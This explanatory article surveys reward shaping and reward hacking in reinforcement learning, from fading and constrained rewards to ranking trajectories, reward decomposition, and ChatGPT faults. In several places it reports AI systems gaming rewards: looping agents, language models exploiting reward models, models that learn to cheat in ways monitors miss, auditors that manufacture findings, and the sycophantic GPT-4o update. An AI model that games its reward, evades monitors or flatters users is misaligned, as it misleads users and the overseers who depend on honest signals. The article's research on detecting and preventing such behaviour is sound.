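Tool use is a good candidate for fading, because a model may need a reward to start using a tool but should later use it only when it helps. Researchers at Tencent tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model with a code interpreter in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025). With no reward for tool calls, the model's early programs often failed because they didn't import a module or print the result, and it soon stopped writing code and reasoned only in text. With a constant reward, it learned to use the interpreter but then made so many calls that it reached its length limit before giving a final answer, and accuracy fell.

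With a fading reward, the model first learned to use the interpreter, and training then focused on accuracy. The full method raised scores on two AIME competitions by up to 3.8 and 6.1 percentage points, but it also replayed the model's past successes, so the gains were not due to the fading reward alone.

*ET-Agent* (2026) fades the sharpness of a reward instead of its weight. If an answer uses $v$ tool calls and its group averages $\bar{v}$, it earns

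$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\sigma (v - \bar{v})}}$$

At $\sigma = 1$, an answer with two more calls than average gets 0.12 and one with two fewer gets 0.88. At $\sigma = 0.1$, they get 0.45 and 0.55. The designers lowered $\sigma$ in each round of training to prevent reward hacking.

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, used the most abrupt fade. They trained a model to use zooming, rotating, flipping and drawing tools to answer questions about images. For the first 200 steps, the model earned rewards only for format and for using the tools correctly, such as zooming in on the right object. For the next 200, it earned rewards only for format and correct answers.

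| Rewards | Rotated and flipped documents | Shrunken infographics | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Answers only | 62.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Tools and answers together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 70.5 |
| Tools first, then answers | 77.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 |

Training on both rewards together was worse than training on answers alone. The staged version was much better on documents and infographics but not on tables, where the tools probably matter less.

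The model kept calling tools in the second stage, after the reward for doing so had ended. It typically called them at a rising rate, presumably because they helped it answer correctly. Less useful habits also seem to have persisted. When the first stage included documents that were already the right way up, the model averaged 6.98 tool calls on the document test and scored 67.1%. Without those easy examples, it averaged 4.26 calls and scored 79.4%.

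### Turning an unwanted event into a constraint

Fading suits a hint, but a prohibition has to last. If the parcel robot should never brake hard when carrying glasses, a penalty that fades to zero eventually permits it. A constraint states the permitted rate directly:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{rate}_k(\pi) \leq d_k \ \text{ for each event } k$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return from the task, $\text{rate}_k$ is the share of steps on which event $k$ occurs, and $d_k$ is the limit. To train under this rule, the program turns the constraint back into a penalty and adjusts its size. The agent receives

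$$R - \sum_k \lambda_k e_k$$

where $\lambda_k$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. From time to time, the program measures the event rate and updates each multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{rate} - d)\big)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the robot may brake hard on at most 5% of steps, the penalty starts at zero, and $\eta = 2$.

| Update | Hard braking | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ |
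|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $2 \times 0.25 = +0.50$ | 0.50 |
| 2 | 15% | $2 \times 0.10 = +0.20$ | 0.70 |
| 3 | 4% | $2 \times (-0.01) = -0.02$ | 0.68 |

A constraint is an event term whose weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. The designer sets the 5% limit, which is easy to interpret, and the program finds the penalty needed to meet it.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach for video game characters. They first showed that fixed weights can work badly. Their agent had to reach a goal in an arena while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, keeping out of lava 99% of the time and almost never running low on energy. They trained a separate agent on every combination of seven possible penalties for each requirement.

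When the only requirement was to look at the marker, the agents trained with each of the seven weights met it, and many navigated well. With two requirements, two of the 49 agents met both and navigated well. With all three, none of the 343 agents did. A finer grid or longer training might have produced some that did, since each agent trained for only 3 million steps, but the 343 runs together took about a billion steps.

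When Roy and colleagues imposed each constraint separately, the agent reached the goal and kept within the limit. They then imposed five constraints at once, adding a speed limit and a 40% limit on time off the ground. The agent satisfied all five but failed the task entirely. A parcel robot could similarly satisfy a limit on hard braking by standing still, but it would deliver nothing.

Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. The agent then met all the constraints and completed the task after 10 million steps of training. It learned much faster when the multiplier for success also raised the weight on the main reward, which included small rewards for getting closer to the goal. The method also worked in a much larger world with buildings, mountains and jump pads, where the agent met four constraints within 50 million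 steps.

Training can also fail when the agent cannot meet a limit. Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, then switched to a feasible limit after 7.5 million steps. With the simple update above, the multiplier had kept growing, and the agent's performance collapsed. Their own version prevented the collapse by making the multipliers and the weight on the main reward add up to 1.

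The step size for adjusting the multipliers still has to be tuned. If the program measures the event rate on old rollouts, it may keep raising the penalty after the agent has improved. Roy and colleagues found that frequent updates from old data made the multipliers overshoot.

The limit also applies to an average over many steps. If all episodes were equally long, a robot could meet a 1% limit on hard braking by never braking hard in 99 episodes and braking hard throughout the hundredth. A designer who wants a limit on every episode has to write a detector for that.

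*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) carries constraints over to the group-based algorithm that developers use for language models.

### Learning how far to trust the added reward

A constraint requires the designer to know what rate is acceptable. With a hint, the designer may not even know whether the event helps. Gupta and colleagues let the training process find out, by measuring what the added reward does to the environment return. In their main experiments the agent trains on

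$$r_\varphi(s,a) = \varphi_1(s,a) + \varphi_2(s)\,R(s,a) + \varphi_3(s)\,r_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$$

where $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the designer's added reward. The parameters $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3$ are adjustable weights that can differ from state to state, and $\varphi_1$ is a correction that the program learns. Training has two levels:

1. The inner loop trains the policy on $r_\varphi$ with an ordinary algorithm.
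2. The outer loop measures the policy's environment return and changes $\varphi$ in the direction that should raise it.

The outer loop has to predict how a different reward would have changed the trained policy. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J$ for its environment return, then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\varphi} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta} \cdot \frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}$$

The first factor is how the return changes with the policy, which ordinary policy gradient methods already estimate. The second is how the policy at the end of the inner loop changes with the reward. Gupta and colleagues approximate it using the fact that a fully trained policy has stopped changing, so they don't have to store the whole training history.

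The outer loop could always avoid risk by ignoring the designer's auxiliary reward. To discourage this, its objective also favours rewards that soon follow a good action, so that an agent can learn from them with a low discount factor.

Gupta and colleagues tested helpful and misleading hints in two standard problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and can score up to 500. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the best score is about 1.

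| Problem and added reward | Two-level method | Plain sum | Difference of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, for copying a good policy | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| CartPole, for copying a bad policy | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar, for copying a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, for high speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The two-level method did slightly worse than the plain sum with one good hint and far better with a bad one. The last column applies the formula for potential-based shaping to rewards that mostly depend on the action, so the usual guarantee does not hold. An agent that copies the good policy on two successive steps receives $\gamma b - b$, where $b$ is the bonus. This is slightly negative, so a good hint discourages copying the good policy. A bad hint can help for the same reason.

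In a small grid world, the agent received a reward of 100 at the goal and a bonus of 50 each time it entered the central square. An ordinary agent could keep collecting more reward by leaving the centre and re-entering it. The outer loop learned a negative weight for the bonus there, which turned it into a penalty.

A third test shows why this method suits reward terms meant as hints better than terms that express preferences. A simulated running robot earned a reward for moving forward and a small penalty for effort. When Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times larger, only the two-level methods still learned to run. Their outer loop scores the policy only by how far it runs, so they corrected a bad weight if the penalty was meant to help the robot run, but overrode the designer's preference if the aim was to save that much energy.

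The method also depends on the environment reward being correct and on the agent being able to obtain it during training. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle had a high measured return, so an outer loop would have favoured the rewards that led to the trick. If the parcel robot never delivers during training, the outer loop has no deliveries with which to compare bonuses. Repeatedly adjusting the rewards also takes extra computation.

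*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2022) describes ROSA, a system that needs no hint from the designer. A second agent learns in which states to add a reward for the first agent, and how much to add. The added rewards have a form similar to a potential difference, and Mguni and colleagues prove that they do not change which policy is best. In a maze with a nearby goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1, the second agent learned to reward the path to the better goal. In another maze, it learned to ignore a large empty area that attracted an agent with a novelty bonus.

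ROSA's second agent receives a penalty each time it switches a reward on, and the designer still has to tune this penalty for each environment. ROSA worked less well when the penalty was outside a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.1.

### Adding penalties as exploits appear

All these methods assume that someone has named the events before training. When the main reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, the policy may find exploits that nobody thought to list. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, described a system called Dynalize that writes new penalties during training. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ at training step $t$ is

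$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x, y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $B_t$ is the current list of penalties, and $h_j$ is 1 if a language-model judge finds behaviour $j$ in the response. If one response scores 0.5 higher than another, the reward model predicts a 62% chance that a person would prefer it, so each penalty cancels a modest preference.

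Every five training steps, another language model reads 32 responses with their scores and describes any bad habits that the reward model appears to reward. The system adds at most one new penalty at a time, which needs examples from at least two prompts and must not duplicate an existing penalty. It removes a penalty when no response in a step triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on counselling and story writing, for 200 steps each. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, which score counselling from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100.

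| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone gave a higher reward and worse responses. About 60% of that model's counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Over 90% of its counselling replies showed at least one of the behaviours Dynalize identified. Its replies averaged more than four of these behaviours each, compared with fewer than two for the model trained with penalties.

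The same language model wrote the penalties, played the patient and judged the counselling. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same conversations, and both also preferred the penalised model. No real patients or counsellors took part in this evaluation.

The system had to reintroduce only one of the 35 penalties in the two runs. It added "Excessive length inflation" to the story-writing list at step 25 and again at step 45. The first version described stories of well over 2,000 words with needless scenes, and the second described ones of over 2,500 words that continued through repeated epilogues. The system also added a closely related penalty for long, repetitive plots at step 30.

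A return like this is unsurprising, because removing a penalty doesn't change the reward model. If the reward model still gives long stories higher scores, training can push the policy back towards writing them. Some penalties, such as the one for asking several questions at once in counselling, stayed on the list until the end because the behaviour never quite disappeared.

Correcting the reward model did not solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 examples of the discovered exploits to its roughly 30,000 training examples and started again. Without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Dynalize generated mostly different penalties this time, which suggests that the policy had found new exploits.

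The system can react to an exploit only after it has appeared in several responses, and judging every response takes extra computation. It may also penalise good behaviour. For example, one counselling penalty applies when a reply spends three or more sentences restating what the person said. Restating is a normal part of counselling, so a counsellor should review any such list of penalties before anyone relies on it.

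### Matching the remedy to the purpose

Roy concludes in the thesis that no single method of specifying rewards suits every application. The choice of method depends mainly on whether the added term is meant as a hint, a requirement or a fix for a faulty reward.

| Purpose of the added term | Suitable remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Help the agent find the task's reward | Fade to zero, or use potential-based shaping if the hint depends only on the state | The fade ends too early, or a bad habit outlasts it |
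| Teach a skill that the agent would otherwise give up, such as using a tool | Reward the skill first, then only the task | Unnecessary use of the skill continues |
| Keep an unwanted event below a known rate | Constraint, with success at the task as a further constraint | The agent obeys by doing nothing, or cannot meet the limit |
| Use a hint of uncertain value when the environment reward is sound | Two-level learning | The outer loop learns little if successes are too rare |
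| Express a preference that may lower the task return | Fixed weight or style parameter | The user cannot see how much performance the preference costs |
| Repair a learned reward whose faults are unknown | Evolving penalties, with human review | Exploits spread before detection and can return after a penalty ends |

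## Testing whether the added terms have changed the goal

Any of these remedies can fail while the total reward keeps rising, so the designer needs other ways to check what the agent has learned. The test that takes the least effort comes before training.

### Ranking trajectories before training

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The designer writes down several trajectories, some clearly better than others, and checks that the better ones earn a higher total reward. For the parcel robot, these could include delivering promptly, looping at the pickup point, holding the parcel until time runs out and never moving. With a bonus of 2 for every pickup and a discount factor of 0.9, looping scores 10.53 and prompt delivery scores 8.56, so the designer can find the fault before training the robot.

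The calculation should use the same discount factor as the training run, because a pickup bonus of 1 is safe at 0.9 but not at 0.99.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied this test to published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. They then compared two outcomes: a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They had enough information to calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the crash had the higher return.

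One of the ten reward functions comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator:

$$r = \Delta d + 0.05\,\Delta v - 0.00002\,\Delta c - 2\,\Delta s - 2\,\Delta o$$

Here $\Delta d$ is the progress along the route since the last step, in metres, and $\Delta v$ is the change in speed, in km/h. The change in collision damage, $\Delta c$, is on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms are the changes in the share of the car that is on the pavement and the share that is in the opposite lane.

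Suppose the destination is 1,000 metres away. A car that crashes halfway earns 500 points for progress. It loses at most 0.00002 for damage and a few points for ending up on the pavement or in the wrong lane. A car that stays parked earns 0, so the weight on damage would have to be about 25 million times larger for the crash to score lower. A designer could easily miss this fault, because a completed trip earns 1,000 and still scores higher than a crash. The fault appears only when the list of trajectories includes doing nothing.

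Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward function allows. Let $p$ be the chance of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Another of the reward functions, for crossing intersections, gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. A car that waits until a 20-second time limit earns −1. If a safe crossing takes ten seconds, it earns 0.5, and a crash after five seconds earns −10.25. The equation then gives $p = 0.86$. A car that crashes once for every six safe crossings therefore earns about the same average reward as one that never sets off.

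None of the nine reward functions required a car to be safer than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers' rough estimate for such a driver. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculations also leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training.

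One argument for small crash penalties is that a car that is still learning crashes often, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can set the true penalty at a realistic level but start training with a smaller one, then raise it to the true value as the car improves.

The review's eight checks include ranking trajectories and calculating the acceptable risk. Failing any of the first five means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

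| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving, without a guarantee that this is safe to add? | Yes in at least 13 of 19 |
| Does a clearly worse drive score higher? | Yes in 7 of 9 |
| Does the reward allow more risk than people would accept? | Yes in all 9, compared with human drivers |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases |
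| Is an important outcome missing? | Yes in all 10, though this is a subjective judgement |
| Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 papers whose researchers described the process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

The reward functions in the 13 papers in the first row rewarded habits such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

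It also helps to compare policies that behave differently from trip to trip. A natural progress term credits a car for the fraction of the route it completes. Under that term, a service that always drops passengers halfway earns as much on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their commutes.

### Logging each term during training

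A list of trajectories covers only the behaviours that someone thought of. Once training starts, the designer should plot the environment return and the count of each event separately. The table gives invented numbers for a parcel robot that receives a reward of 10 for a delivery and 2 for every pickup. All figures are undiscounted averages per episode.

| Training steps | Deliveries | Pickups | Environment return | Pickup reward | Total |
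|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 30,000 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 40,000 | 0.30 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 |

The total rises in every row, but deliveries peak at 30,000 steps and then almost disappear. Deliveries per pickup give an earlier warning, falling from 0.40 to 0.30 between 20,000 and 30,000 steps, while deliveries are still increasing.

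At least one of the logged measures should have no influence on the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that penalising a language model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean either that the model has become honest or that it has become harder to catch. A second detector that never affects the reward can help distinguish the two.

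Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, logged several measures while training a language model to audit other models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first two rewards were a score for how concerning the findings were and a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted a behaviour. Both failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

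A judge then compared pairs of investigations, and half of the training focused on avoiding false alarms. Audit quality, false alarms and realism were tracked separately. Realism rose from 4.6 to 14.0 although no reward targeted it directly, which is better evidence of improvement than a rise in a rewarded score.

When a rollout looks odd, the designer can go back to ranking trajectories. Knox and colleagues suggest calculating the return of the odd rollout and of a version changed just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour. If the odd rollout has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole. In a mild case from one of the driving papers, racing cars took poor lines through corners because their reward favoured the centre of the track.

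### Removing one term at a time

If deliveries fall, an ablation can show which term is responsible. The designer trains the agent again from the start with one weight set to zero and everything else unchanged. The designer has to compare the two versions by environment return, because their total rewards include different terms. Each version also needs several runs, since the same training program can produce quite different agents.

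Removing terms one at a time can mislead when two of them overlap. Knox and colleagues describe a reward function with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which discourage damage to the car. If either penalty is enough to prevent crashes, removing one changes little, and the designer may conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would bring the crashes back. Removing one term can also make it seem solely responsible for a problem caused by the combination. Kliem and Dasgupta's defending vessel did worse with two added terms than with either one alone, so removing either would have improved its performance.

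An ablation may show that adding a term lowers the environment return, but not whether the term changed the best policy or only the policy that training found. To tell these apart, the designer can take the agents trained with and without the term and score both on the reward that includes it.

Suppose the robot trained without the pickup bonus averages 0.7 deliveries and 0.9 pickups. It would earn $7 + 1.8 = 8.8$ under the reward with the bonus, while the looping robot in the last row of the table earns 18.5. The worse robot earns more, so longer training would not help. Now suppose the robot trained with the bonus had settled at 0.3 deliveries and 1 pickup, for a total of 5. The better robot would then earn more under both rewards, so the problem would be that training failed to find the better policy.

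Knox and colleagues closely studied ten driving papers. Eight used shaping, but only three of those eight reported returns. The other five used other measures of performance, so readers could not tell how much of the bad driving came from the reward and how much from incomplete learning.

The designer can also switch a term off late in training and continue training the same agent. If the environment return then rises, the term had been holding the agent back at that stage, even if it helped earlier. If the return doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent can keep habits it learned from the term after the term is removed.

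### Splitting a value estimate by reward term

Ablation needs a new training run for each term. Reward decomposition looks inside a single agent and asks which term tipped a particular choice. It splits each Q-value, or estimated return, into one part for each term:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

Each $Q_c^\pi$ estimates the future reward from term $c$ alone, assuming the agent follows policy $\pi$ after the action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) traces the idea to van Seijen and colleagues, who trained a separate estimate for each term in 2017 to make learning more efficient. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed using these estimates as explanations, because a single Q-value does not show the reasons for and against an action.

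Suppose the parcel robot gets a reward of 2 for its first pickup only and a small penalty for hard braking. It stands beside the parcel and can either carry or push it, and it does not switch methods once it starts. The braking figures are invented, and the others come from the earlier calculations.

| Reward term | Carry | Push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 6.56 | 7.29 | −0.73 |
| First pickup | 2.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
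| Hard braking | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Total | 8.36 | 7.24 | +1.12 |

The robot carries the parcel because of the pickup bonus, although both of the other terms favour pushing. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows one as a bar chart of four types of reward, comparing two actions that affect a robot's speed. For agents with many terms, a shorter version called the minimal sufficient explanation lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the pickup bonus is enough, because its advantage of 2.00 is greater than the combined disadvantages of $0.73 + 0.15$.

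This table is a clear sign that the bonus has changed the robot's choice. That is a problem if the designer added the bonus only to speed up learning. If the bonus is meant to express a preference for carrying, it is working, though it reduces the delivery reward by 0.73.

The table does not show what the robot would do if the designer removed the bonus and retrained it, because its later behaviour would change too. For example, a robot that earns 2 for every pickup may have learned to loop. Just after lifting the parcel, it can drop the parcel at once or carry it one more step. Either way, it will drop the parcel and never deliver it, so the delivery entries for both actions are 0. Comparing the entries shows that the pickup reward determines the robot's choice, but not that the robot is giving up a delivery.

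The estimates are also only as accurate as the network that learned them. In actor-critic algorithms, which are widely used, one network chooses actions and another estimates values, and the chosen action may not be the one with the highest estimated value. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues) extends decomposition to many of these algorithms to help diagnose why training fails.

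Decomposition also cannot reveal a faulty detector. For the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle, it could correctly attribute the choice to the environment reward, which would look reassuring. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that such explanations may help laypeople understand an agent's objectives, but that more work is needed to make them something people can act on.

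A related method, from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025), trains an agent to predict the outcomes at each future step after an action. For the parcel robot, these predictions would show that pushing delivers the parcel one step sooner, which accounts for the 0.73.

### When a reward is safe to optimise

An agent can pass all these tests and still have a reward that would favour worse behaviour if training continued. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is impossible. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward used in training. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns of a policy under the two rewards, the pair is hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

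$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy return while lowering the true return. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

The result applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Across all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same restriction holds within the set of policies that are close to the best, and within the set of those that are nearly deterministic.

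The reason is that the expected return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $F_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Small changes to the action probabilities can shift these counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two returns rise and fall together in every such direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

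Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choices are deterministic, but hackable if they can be random. For example, cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy gives the better policy a lower score.

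Potential-based shaping passes the test because, with the correct treatment of final states, it changes every policy's return by the same amount. An ordinary event term usually fails, even when its weight leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the parcel robot cannot push and earns 1 for each pickup, so that prompt delivery is still the best policy. Compare a robot that picks up the parcel and holds it forever with one that completes 5% of its deliveries and otherwise does nothing. The first earns a total of 1, with no environment reward, while the second earns a total of 0.38, including 0.33 of environment reward. Adding the pickup reward therefore reverses the ranking of these two policies.

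An agent trained on a hackable reward may still behave well. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that training may never reach. For any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, useful proxies that are unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward always exist. They advise training in a safe and controlled setting and validating the policy before using it. This advice suits event terms because tests on a policy can support using that policy, but they can't show that the reward is safe for further training.

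### Stronger agents and new situations

A test result may stop being valid when the agent becomes more capable. Pan and colleagues gave early evidence of this in 2022, when they wrote faulty rewards by hand for several simulated environments and compared agents of different ability. As Skalse and colleagues describe the results, reward hacking appeared in five of nine settings. In some runs the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a test before the collapse would not have revealed the problem.

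The agents in that study were far weaker than current ones, but Hu and colleagues note that language models have found more varied and sophisticated ways of cheating as they have become more capable. They propose confining what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, this also removed cheating that monitors had missed, though they used only small models and simple monitors.

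A newer test, developed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI in 2026, asks whether reinforcement learning makes a language model care about whatever produces its reward. The researchers take copies of a model from different points in its training. They use invented documents to teach each copy what its grader likes and what another authority, such as users or the law, likes. They then measure which of the two each copy tries to please.

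*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect the original researchers found did not appear. One model cannot settle the question, but the result suggests that this kind of training does not always produce reward seekers.

An agent may also behave well in training for a reason that fails elsewhere. If every parcel in training is red, a robot that has learned to deliver parcels and one that has learned to deliver red things earn the same rewards, and no test in the training building will distinguish them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.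 Conspicuous features strongly influenced what the agents pursued there, and goals from early training could persist. A designer who has faded out a bonus therefore has reason to test the agent where the event it rewarded is still available but no longer useful.

### Measuring what training selects for

Most of these tests look for a change in behaviour after it has happened. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning setups. They want to help developers identify and remove the pressures behind misaligned traits, and to replace arguments about what training probably encourages with measurements.

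The separate logs allow a much simpler calculation in the same spirit. Suppose a language model earns 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a short one, and the designer wants to know why it has stopped checking its work. These numbers are invented:

| Answers to the same prompts | Correct | Short | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With checking | 60% | 40% | 1.00 |
| Without checking | 50% | 80% | 1.30 |

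Skipping the check loses 0.10 in correctness reward and gains 0.40 in length reward, so the length term leads training to favour skipping. Its weight would have to fall below 0.25 for training to favour checking. The calculation does not prove that checking makes an answer longer or more accurate, because checked answers may differ in other ways. Training can make a trait more common because it tends to occur together with something that earns a reward.

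How quickly a trait spreads also depends on how common it is already. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for GRPO, the algorithm that compares answers within a group. If a fraction $f$ of rollouts show a behaviour and their average advantage is $\bar{A}$, then each batch of training raises the behaviour's log-weight, the logarithm of its relative weight in the policy, by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot f \cdot \bar{A}$$

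where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training setup. The report compares predicted with actual changes in reward across 318 training runs. Predictions were more accurate when they used both the behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward.

The formula suggests one way an abrupt change can happen. In the simplest case, there are two kinds of answer, and the gap in reward between them, measured in standard deviations, is constant. The kind with the higher reward then takes almost as long to grow from 1% to 2% of answers as from 2% to 50%. A designer who reads 50 rollouts while that kind is still at 1% has about a 60% chance of seeing no example of it.

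## Faults traced to added reward signals in ChatGPT

Added rewards appear to have caused three faults in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. One version flattered its users, another presented arithmetic as web searches, and several kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI investigated each fault and described its findings, but it published no ablations, so the evidence that a particular reward was responsible is stronger for some faults than for others.

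The rewards also differ in how precisely they can be measured. A program can log thumbs-up presses and web tool calls exactly because they are discrete events. "Nerdy", the personality behind the goblins, is a style that an answer can have to varying degrees, so detecting it requires judgement.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

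OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

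This can happen even if nobody lowers the weight on the primary signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and the weighted thumbs signal favours the flattering answer by 0.25. The candid answer still leads by 0.15. If a second change favours flattery by another 0.25, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. The two changes could each pass a separate test and still fail in combination. OpenAI tests many small changes separately before combining them, and each of the April changes had looked beneficial alone.

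OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. To reduce the worst effects, the company changed the system prompt that night (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The return to the old version is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but not that the thumbs signal did, because the rollback undid every change at once. OpenAI's explanation also changed within days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account attributed it to several changes and described this as an early assessment.

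### What the launch tests missed

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

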